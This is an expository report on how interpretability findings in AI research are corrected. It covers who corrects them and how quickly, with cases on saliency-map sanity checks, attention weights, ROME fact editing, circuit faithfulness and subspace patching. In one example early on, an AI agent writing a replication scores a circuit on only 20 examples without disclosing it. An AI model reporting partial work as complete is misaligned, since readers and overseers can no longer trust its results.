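# Who corrects interpretability claims, and how quickly

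## What counts as a correction of an interpretability claim, and who can make one?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain, in terms a person can understand, what happens inside neural networks. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets its internal numbers, of which there can be billions, and no one can tell what they do together just by looking at them. An explanation of those numbers is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches how the network actually reaches its output. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that a convincing but false explanation can give people unwarranted confidence in a system. Researchers have since narrowed, re-explained or dropped many of the field's well-known findings. Examining who made these corrections, and how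 quickly, requires some terms for describing both the networks and the corrections.

### What the researchers look at

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. These numbers are the network's activations, and a neuron is one position in a list. In networks that recognize images, some neurons respond to things a person can name. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a car detector that takes input from wheel detectors and checks whether they fire below the car.

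Language models turned out to be harder to interpret because most of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each set of activations as a few active items from a very large learned dictionary. Each item is called a latent, and researchers often read it as one concept. Anthropic's team found over 30 million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. When they amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

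Researchers use two older tools to answer simpler questions. A saliency map is meant to mark the parts of an input, such as pixels or words, that drove the output. In the common version, the researcher calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colors the picture accordingly. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen concept, such as whether a model is about to refuse a request. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it.

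Other researchers look for circuits, sets of components that together carry out one identifiable task. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Claude model activated "Texas" on the way from "Dallas" to "Austin", and the chain of components behind this is a circuit. The standard test of such a story is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces some activations with those from another input. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Run the network on the second prompt, but at one component $k$ paste in the activation from the first, and see whether the answer moves from Rome toward Paris. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the score as

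$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{Colosseum run with } k \text{ patched}) - F(\text{Colosseum run}),$$

where $F$ could be the strength of the network's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". A large $\Delta_F(k)$ suggests that $k$ contributes to the answer. Unfortunately the result can depend on the details. Measuring $F$ in probabilities instead of raw output scores can reorder the components, and a badly chosen second prompt can push the network into states it never normally enters.

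Two checks can catch impressive results that mean little. A baseline is a simpler method run on the same task to see whether the new method adds anything. A random-network control runs the new method on an untrained or scrambled network. If the pictures or labels still look convincing, they probably depend little on what the original network learned.

### From a measurement to a claim

Here, an interpretability claim is a published statement about what some part of a network represents or does, or about what a method for finding this out can deliver. Such claims often go further than the experiment behind them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts both evidence and claims into three levels. A probe that predicts refusal shows an association. Changing the activations and finding that the model refuses more or less often gives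 evidence from an intervention, though only for the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim states what the model would have done on one particular prompt if one activation had been different, and few experiments support such a claim. The paper also puts "encodes" and "the circuit" at this highest level, because these words suggest that the network uses the thing found, or that no other circuit does the same job.

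A pilot study of 50 papers compared the wording of 185 claims with the evidence offered for them. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording implied stronger evidence than the method provides. Large language models coded the claims, and people checked some of the results. Treating conventional phrases more leniently lowers the figure to 47%. The study rightly warns against citing the figure as proof that the field's findings are untrustworthy, because a paper can overstate the results of a sound experiment.

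The wording of a claim still affects what counts as a correction. Suppose researchers describe "the circuit" for a task in their abstract but write in the discussion that others may exist, and another group later finds a second one. The new finding contradicts the abstract but is consistent with the discussion. It narrows the original claim, so calling that claim false would be too harsh.

### Five kinds of correction

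A correction is public work showing that an earlier claim was wrong, too broad, wrongly explained or less useful than people believed. The mildest kind fixes a coding or data error. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from a replication written by an AI agent. The agent scored a circuit on only the first 20 examples, without disclosing this, and got a correlation of 0.66. A rerun on the full data gave 0.72, and the claim still held. In human-written projects, the same study found missing code and a notebook file that would not open because of unclosed brackets, but it documents no later repair. A broken file stops others from checking a claim but does not show that the claim is wrong.

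Sometimes a test shows that a claim is false. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the learned parameters of image classifiers and found that some popular saliency maps barely changed, so those maps could not have shown what the networks had learned.

A correction can narrow a claim without refuting it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude models can sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations. An online post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports no instance in that openly released model that met Lindsey's strict criterion. This null result bears only on how far the finding extends beyond Claude. The post also cites a 2026 replication by Lederman and Mahowald, who found that large open models can detect that something is odd without identifying what it is.

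A correction can also keep the data and replace the explanation. In peer-reviewed papers, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn multiplication in mathematical groups. According to Lan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues reconciled the two accounts in 2025, finding that each was partly right and that their experimental methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

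The last kind of correction concerns usefulness. It shows that a method works, but no better than a simple baseline. In 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether SAE latents could separate the facts that a small language model stores, and found that the latents struggled to match the model's plain neurons. Such a result removes a reason to prefer the latents on that task, but it doesn't show that they are meaningless.

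These categories overlap. If a finding depended entirely on a coding error, fixing the error also shows that the claim is false, and the more serious description applies.

### Who the correctors are

The corrector is the person or group who publishes the correction. What matters for the comparison is the relation to the original claim, since that decides what the corrector stands to lose. Six classes cover most cases:

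- Original authors, who correct a claim they made themselves.
- Colleagues in the same organization, who had no part in the claim but share an employer, and often a publicity department, with those who did.
- Invested insiders, who did not make the claim but had built their own research on the same method. Someone who has spent two years training SAEs and then publishes a comparison that SAEs lose belongs here.
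- Rival labs, meaning other companies that develop AI models or sell interpretability tools.
- University groups without an earlier stake in the method.
- Critics who argue against a research program without running tests.

Madsen and colleagues are a good example of the last class. They use argument and other people's experiments to reject both of the field's main approaches, which are building networks that explain themselves and explaining finished networks. They are also academics, from Mila, Polytechnique Montréal, Harvard and McGill, which shows how easily a paper can belong to two classes.

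Author lists make it even harder to say who is making a correction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a long review of the field's unsolved questions, was written by employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind together with researchers from MIT and Harvard, among others. It cites the dispute over group multiplication, in which its second author, Bilal Chughtai, made the first of the two competing claims. Many of his co-authors had no stake in that dispute.

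Researchers also change employers. Chris Olah, who started one of the first systematic programs for interpreting networks neuron by neuron, pursued it at Google, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. If he now withdrew a claim from his Google years, the correction would come from both its original author and a rival company.

This report classifies a correction by its authors' affiliations and prior stake on the date of publication. A paper whose authors fall into several classes is counted in each. If a doctoral student refutes a company's claim and later takes a job there, the paper stays in the university class, because the job cannot have influenced it, although the hope of one might have. The rule is awkward for work done before joining a company but published afterwards, such as the work marked in a footnote in the review by Sharkey and colleagues as done before joining Anthropic. Such work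 counts as the company's even though the company did not pay for it.

Independent researchers and nonprofit groups don't fit well into the six classes. Second Look Research, for instance, exists to replicate AI safety and interpretability studies and has no rival method to defend. Where such a group made the correction, this report describes the group instead of assigning it to a class.

### Four dates for every case

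The time to correction runs from the day the claim's first public version appeared. Using the first version avoids some confusion about dates. Lan and colleagues date the saliency test by Adebayo and colleagues to 2018, while Joshi and colleagues date it to 2020, presumably from a later revision of the same paper.

The next date is that of the first public doubt, when somebody says openly that the claim may be wrong and gives a reason. An argument without an experiment is enough, so critics such as Madsen and colleagues can set this date. It is the hardest of the four to establish, because doubts about interpretability papers circulate in forum posts, social media threads and chat servers, where they get buried or deleted. The earliest doubt found today may not have been the first.

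The first decisive test of a claim is the first public experiment whose result undercuts it, and the correction lag is the time from the claim to that test. Choosing the test takes some judgment. In the dispute over group multiplication, the 2024 paper was the first to report evidence against the 2023 account, so the lag is about one year. It would be about two years if measured to the 2025 test that settled the dispute. The cases use the earlier date because the claim is in doubt from then on, even if later work supports part of it.

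The last date is the change in practice, when researchers visibly stop using a method, add a control to their papers or move to another question. The uptake lag is the time from the correction to this change. It can be very long, and some corrections have no such date.

### How far the cases can be trusted

The cases are hand-picked, well-known claims, and this selection favors claims that were corrected. A famous finding attracts people who want to test it, and a refutation is often part of what made it famous. An error that nobody noticed in a little-read paper cannot appear. We can therefore use the cases to compare who made known corrections and how long they took, but not to estimate how many interpretability claims are wrong. The correction times also have further biases.

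Other fields can make that estimate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and 151 of the claims (55.1%) replicated. FORRT's public atlas of replications comes close to giving two of the four dates, because it records outcomes and the year of the earliest replication, which is 2023 for *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*.

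A short search of recent preprints and the web found no comparable dataset of corrections in interpretability. The closest is the pilot by Joshi and colleagues, whose coding sheet has a field for whether each claim was replicated, partly replicated or not replicated. They looked for evidence in citations, code repositories, forum posts and authors' retrospectives. They have not published their list of papers, and the replication tables are commented out in their analysis script.

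The remaining three collections measure related things, but none tracks who corrected a claim, or when. Bai and colleagues reran 30 research outputs and found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of them, but only ten of the 30 were human-written projects. *Mechanist* (2026) mainly tests AI systems, on whether they can design and run experiments to test claims from 16 recent papers. *Position* (2026) checks whether ten papers disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims.

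## Who corrected the early claims about saliency maps, attention and feature visualization?

Most of the people who corrected the early claims about saliency maps had worked on saliency maps themselves, and several had a competing method. Teams made up largely of Google researchers ran the two best-known tests, in 2017 and 2018, and one of the methods they criticized had authors at Google too. Other researchers later criticized the 2018 test, including some whose own method does badly on it.

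### From gradients to guided backpropagation

In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, presented the common kind of saliency map, which measures the effect of a slight change in each pixel. If a network gives the picture $x$ a score $S(x)$ for the class "dog", the map is the gradient

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which has one number per pixel. The map was good enough to start off an algorithm that cuts the object out of the picture.

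Gradient maps look noisy, however. A year later Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, published a cleaner variant, now known as guided backpropagation. They worked at the University of Freiburg, and their paper was mainly about whether image networks need a certain type of layer. Most units in these networks pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. To compute a gradient, the software works backward from the score, and at each unit it lets a value through only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also requires the value itself to be positive:

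$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l}>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\cdot R^{l+1}.$$

Here $f^{l}$ is the unit's activation, $R^{l+1}$ is the value arriving from the layer above, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the middle factor gives the ordinary gradient.

Four other methods matter for what follows:

- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
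- Integrated gradients, published by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan in March 2017, adds up gradients on the way from a reference picture, usually a black one, to the real picture. It then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two pictures.
- Grad-CAM computes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.
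- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from 2015, divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

### The first doubts

If a map explains why a network answered "tabby cat", the map for a different class should look different. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) tested this on a picture of a cat, using the class the network predicted and several classes picked at random. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

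They were confirming a finding that three groups, each with its own saliency method, had reported in 2016 and 2017. Andrea Vedaldi, who co-wrote one of the 2016 papers, had also co-written the 2013 gradient paper. The other groups included the inventors of Grad-CAM and several inventors of LRP. Nie and colleagues, from Rice University and Baylor College of Medicine, explained the finding by proving that in a small network with random weights and enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input picture.

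The proof uses the fact that a filter that responds to a patch of the picture must resemble that patch slightly. Guided backpropagation adds up the responding filters using only positive weights, so the slight resemblances accumulate and the patch reappears. The plain gradient uses both positive and negative weights, so the resemblances cancel out and leave noise. With filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colors, on the order of a thousand filters is enough for a close copy. Guided backpropagation could therefore produce the crisp picture that made it attractive even from a network that had learned nothing.

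### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, looked for a change that alters the saliency map but not the network's behavior. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, subtracted 1 from every pixel, and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. If a unit computes $w^{T}x + b$ and every input shifts by $m$, replacing $b$ with $b - w^{T}m$ leaves the result unchanged. The two networks therefore have the same weights, activations and accuracy (98.3%), so a reliable method should produce the same map for both.

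Gradient × input and LRP produced different maps. Integrated gradients passed with a black reference picture but failed with a reference of all zeros, which is no longer black after the shift. When the team shifted the inputs by a picture of checkered boxes instead, the boxes appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every reference they tried. Guided backpropagation passed even though its maps hardly depend on the class in question, so passing the test can mean little.

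PatternAttribution also passed with both kinds of shift. It estimates its reference point from how the data vary, so it compensates for a constant shift by design. Six of the eight authors had helped to invent it, and the authors could expect it to do well on this test. The failures they reported are still real, and anyone can check the algebra. Kindermans and colleagues also pointed out that normalizing the data removes the problem for some methods and for this type of shift.

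Five of the eight authors listed Google Brain as their affiliation, and the other three listed the Technical University of Berlin. The test came about eight months after the first version of the integrated gradients paper.

### Scrambling the network

The random-network control asks for less than the constant-shift test, since a method passes if scrambling the network changes its map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran it on several networks, including Inception v3, a widely used image classifier. For one picture of a junco, a small bird, the procedure goes like this:

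1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which outputs the class scores, with random numbers.
3. Compute the map for the same picture again and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Scramble the next block of layers down and repeat, until after 17 rounds no learned weights are left.

One similarity measure was the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The team calculated it both with and without the maps' plus and minus signs. Another measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

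The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as more of the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of the bird was still visible after several rounds of randomization. The correlation with the original map stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when signs were included.

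In a second experiment, the team shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of these shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer, although the digit was now unrelated to its label. In a medical example, the guided backpropagation map of a bone X-ray looked virtually the same for a network trained to estimate a patient's age and for one with random weights.

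Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no training data. Edges often coincide with the object in an image, so a viewer who expects the map to highlight the object will think that it has. Researchers have since applied the control to other tools, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists plausible-looking explanations of random networks from probes and sparse autoencoders as well.

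All six authors had ties to Google. Adebayo and colleagues' conference slides list five of them under Google Brain, one of whom was also at UC Berkeley. The slides list Julius Adebayo under MIT, with a note that he did the work during a Google residency. He and Been Kim had also worked on the constant-shift test. Kim also co-authored SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of a picture. The maps from its gradient version changed, as they should, when the labels were random.

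### A reply from down the hall

The split result for integrated gradients was a retreat from an earlier claim. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a 2018 workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, had reported that networks with random weights produce explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained ones. Two of the three researchers who introduced integrated gradients, both at Google, replied in June 2018.

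Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, traced the high correlation to two choices in the analysis. The first was ignoring signs, which treated pixels that counted for the answer the same as pixels that counted against it. The second was including black pixels in the comparison. Integrated gradients always gives zero to a pixel that matches the reference picture, and nearly 80% of a typical digit image is as black as the reference. Any two maps of the same digit therefore agree on most pixels, whatever the networks have learned. Two lists of random positive numbers reach a rank correlation above 0.8 if half the entries in each are replaced with zeros at the same positions.

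When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. It stayed there because both maps are multiplied by the same input image, and two maps made by multiplying that image by random numbers correlate at 0.42 on average. Keeping the signs brought the original measure down to zero. They did not claim to have shown that integrated gradients is trustworthy, and they agreed that the usual visualizations could mislead, since people look at them and not at the numbers.

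A note on the workshop paper says that the full version addresses these concerns, and it does report the correlation both ways. The original authors narrowed their claim within the year, after a reply from colleagues whose method was at stake. The method that still failed most clearly in the final paper came from Freiburg. Two facts count against reading this as favoritism: the flaw in the first analysis was real, and the finding about guided backpropagation agrees with what Nie and colleagues had derived independently.

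### Can the control itself mislead?

Three later papers argued that a method can fail the scrambling test for the wrong reasons. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues reran the test in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). All the methods they tested that leave the gradients unmodified responded to scrambling. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggested that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients, and that the size of this effect depends on how one scrambles the weights.

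Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A random network may respond to the digit simply because nothing else is there, and the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit too. Similar maps then say nothing about the method. To measure the effect of training properly, they argued, one has to average over different tasks $t$ for which the same picture could serve:

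$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big]\,\Pr(t \mid x),$$

where $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is the random network and $E$ is the map.

They then built tasks in which the right map differs from the obvious one. In one task, each image paired an object from one group of classes with an object from another, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from the first group. A network trained to about 77% accuracy on these images produced guided backpropagation maps that highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both objects. Guided backpropagation passed on such tasks, as did the plain gradient.

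This counterexample is enough to disprove the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It is less reassuring for someone using the method on ordinary photographs, where the maps of trained and random networks are still hard to tell apart. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, although they knew from the task's design which object the maps should highlight. Yona was at the Weizmann Institute and Greenfeld at Jether Energy Research, and neither had a method of their own in the comparison.

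Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, had more at stake, because at least four of the six had co-written the 2015 paper on LRP, which scores poorly on the scrambling test. They started from a contradiction between that test and a second one, in which they blurred the 30 regions that a map ranked highest and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on the blurring test, but the ranking was reversed on the scrambling test. The blurring test was a variant of one that five of the six had published earlier, so they were judging their own method by a measure they had helped to develop.

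Their best argument depends on neither LRP nor blurring. One factor in the SSIM formula for two maps $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how the two maps vary together, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ how much each varies by itself, and $C$ is a constant. For unrelated noise $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero, which makes the similarity very low. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of the plain gradient's good result may come from its noisiness.

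Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when a network's weights are scrambled from the top layer down. Until the scrambling reaches the lower layers, those layers still respond to the hat and not to the lake. The researchers proved that a group of weak activations is unlikely to outweigh a group of much stronger ones when the weights above them are random. In a network with connections that skip layers, scrambling one layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original scores, so a map that hardly changed was correct.

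This second argument applies better to the early rounds of the test than to the final round. Once every layer is random, the network has no learned features left to preserve, yet the guided backpropagation maps in the 2018 study still looked the same. Yona and Greenfeld's objection does apply to that final round. Neither group rejected the requirement that a map must depend on the network it explains. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a pass-or-fail check but stop using the similarity score to rank the methods that pass.

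### Attention weights

A similar dispute arose over attention in language models. Older text classifiers often used a recurrent network, which reads a sentence in order and computes a list of numbers at each word. Attention then gives each list a weight and adds up the weighted lists. Many researchers took the weights to show which words mattered. Because the weights are part of the computation, a separate explanation method seemed unnecessary.

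As Madsen and colleagues explain, the attention weights describe how much each intermediate list contributes to the sum. But the recurrent network has already mixed information between words. In "not good", the list computed at "good" may also carry information about "not", so a large weight there doesn't tell us which word was decisive. The weights therefore describe the last step of the computation exactly but may be wrong about which words mattered.

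Madsen and colleagues cite five papers critical of attention, including Jain and Wallace (2019) and Serrano and Smith (2019). Those two appeared four years after the attention paper that Madsen and colleagues cite as the classic example. One of the five is by Madsen himself, so the list represents one side of the dispute and doesn't show how well attention's defenders could answer.

### Who corrected what

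Feature visualization grew out of the same early work as saliency maps. The 2013 gradient paper also described how to synthesize an image that represents a class, and researchers later made such images for single neurons. The tests above all examined maps of existing images, so their results can't be extended to synthesized ones, and the comparison below excludes feature visualization.

| Claim | First test against it | Correctors' relation to the claim | Correction lag |
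|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation shows what drove the answer (2014) | Maps hardly change with the class (2016) | Authors of competing methods | About 2 years |
| LRP assigns importance to pixels (2015) | Constant shift, Kindermans and colleagues | Mostly authors of a competing method | Over 2 years |
| Integrated gradients assigns importance to pixels (2017) | Constant shift, Kindermans and colleagues | Partly colleagues at Google, mostly authors of a competing method | 8 months |
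| Explanations barely change in random networks (workshop paper, 2018) | Signs and black pixels, Sundararajan and Taly | Authors of a criticized method, also at Google | A few months |
| Scrambling shows which methods to reject (October 2018) | Retests on other tasks, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, then Yona and Greenfeld | No method of their own at stake, in the case of Yona and Greenfeld | Almost 3 years |

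The shortest lags were in disputes inside Google, where critics and authors could talk to each other. Sundararajan and Taly, for example, thank Adebayo and Kim for helpful discussions. But researchers with a stake in a method did not always respond quickly. Binder and colleagues had good reason to defend LRP, yet their reply came four years after the full version of the scrambling test. Researchers with competing methods also had a reason to look for faults in each other's work, and the faults they found hold up because others could repeat the calculations on public networks and standard images.

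## What happened when rival labs and universities retested claims about language models?

Companies and universities checked each other's claims about language models in 2023 and 2024. Google researchers retested two claims from university groups, and a Stanford group retested one from OpenAI. Two other disputes, about a circuit and about a refinement of activation patching, also involved nonprofits and independent researchers. In most of these cases, the critics could reproduce the original measurements but disagreed about what those measurements meant.

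The models were all transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In every layer, attention heads add information from other tokens to that list, and a block called the multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of a computation on that token alone. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

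### Where a model stores a fact

A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must hold that fact somewhere in its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place with a form of activation patching that they named causal tracing. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations.
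2. Add random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved activation restored, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Meng and colleagues at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to disrupt the model's recall, then restored individual internal states. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

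They then tried to change a fact at that place. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) alters one weight matrix $W$ in one MLP. It computes a list of numbers $k$ that represents the subject, and a list $v$ that would make the model give the new answer if the MLP produced it. The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that } \hat{W}k = v,$$

where $C$ summarizes the MLP's usual inputs, so that other facts change as little as possible, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the error $v - Wk$. On a standard test the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

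If tracing shows where a fact is, an edit should work best on facts with a strong trace at the edited layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact, whereas the original paper had compared averages. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly, and applied ROME at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

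$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

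The critics were from Google Research and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Hase and Bansal had published their own methods in 2021 for updating a model's beliefs, and Been Kim had co-written the scrambling test for saliency maps. The critics thanked Kevin Meng and David Bau, the ROME paper's first two authors, for discussing the conclusions.

Hase and colleagues did not reject causal tracing. They think it shows where information is during a run, which is a different question from where to edit, and that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. That would explain why ROME works at so many layers, but it would also make a successful edit poor evidence of where the original fact was.

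A later retest, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), examined whether a ROME edit carries over when the same fact is stated in reverse or with synonyms. Scores on both were much lower than on the edited statement, so ROME seems to change an association between particular words more than it changes the model's knowledge of the fact.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

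Suppose a sentence mentions that Mary and John visited a store, and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". A language model should complete it with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, explained how GPT-2 small does this. The circuit it describes has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal where the repeated name first appeared. Other heads in layers 9 to 11, called "name movers", then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the end.

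One of their three criteria for the circuit was faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behavior. To measure this, researchers have to disable everything outside the circuit. They can do this in several ways, such as setting the other heads' outputs to zero or replacing them with an average over many sentences.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices, such as how to replace the output of heads outside the circuit. In an invented example, the full model scores "Mary" 3.5 points higher than "John", with 3.0 points coming from the circuit and 0.5 from the other heads. If the other heads are set to zero, the circuit reproduces 3.0 of the 3.5 points, or 86%. If they are instead set to their average over similar sentences,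 and that average contributes 0.4 points, the score rises to 97%. The circuit is the same in both tests, but the second score includes what the other heads contribute from features common to all such sentences. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of method changes the task the circuit has to perform.

Joseph Miller worked at FAR AI, another nonprofit. His two co-authors, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, were independent. Chughtai had published one of the two contradictory accounts of group multiplication, and Saunders had co-written OpenAI's neuron explanations, discussed below.

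Their result shows that a faithfulness percentage means little unless researchers describe how they obtained it, but it does not show that Wang and colleagues picked the wrong heads. Wang and colleagues had also been fairly careful, since their abstract mentions remaining gaps in their understanding. *Position* still faults them for not stating whether the circuit includes every pathway that matters. This omission was normal practice, as none of the 30 papers in its larger audit had a section on such assumptions.

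The circuit has stayed in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task, partly so that its results could be compared with existing work on the circuit. In that study, GPT-2 small solved 79.7% of the prompts. Other researchers have reported 91.6% and 96% for the same model and task, presumably because they used different sentences or scoring rules. Even the behavior the circuit is supposed to explain therefore depends on the setup.

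### Directions that seem to carry information

Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's whole output, although the output may carry several pieces of information at once. In 2023, Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford proposed a finer tool, distributed alignment search (DAS). It patches only one direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, and leaves the rest alone. If a component has activations $a_A$ on one prompt and $a_B$ on another, patching from the first into the second along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

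$$a_B + (v^{\top}a_A - v^{\top}a_B)\,v.$$

DAS searches for the $v$ that changes the model's answer in the desired way. Researchers can then interpret $v$ as where the network represents the relevant information.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a search can succeed for the wrong reason. Their example is a network that copies a number. From the input $x$ it computes three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is

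$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output. $h_1$ has no effect on the output. $h_2$ could affect it, but $h_2$ is zero for every input.

Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$:

1. The hidden values are $(5, 0, 5)$ for the input 5 and $(1, 0, 1)$ for the input 1.
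2. Along $v$ they measure $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the difference is $4/\sqrt{2}$.
3. Adding this difference times $v$, which is $(2, 2, 0)$, to $(1, 0, 1)$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$.
4. The output is $0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5$.

The output matches the one for input 5, so $v$ appears to carry the number, but the patch didn't change $h_3$. It used the variation in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, to activate $h_2$, which is normally inactive. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would have left the output at 1.

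The same thing can happen in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the heads that signal the repeated name's position and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on its activations and still found a direction that reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. Patching the whole MLP should then have reduced the preference too, but it slightly increased it. At least three quarters of the dimensions in these activations have no effect on the MLP's output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They also found such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

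DAS did better on the residual stream after layer 8. The direction it found there reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model now tended to prefer the wrong name. After a comparable removal, the reduction was still 127.5%.

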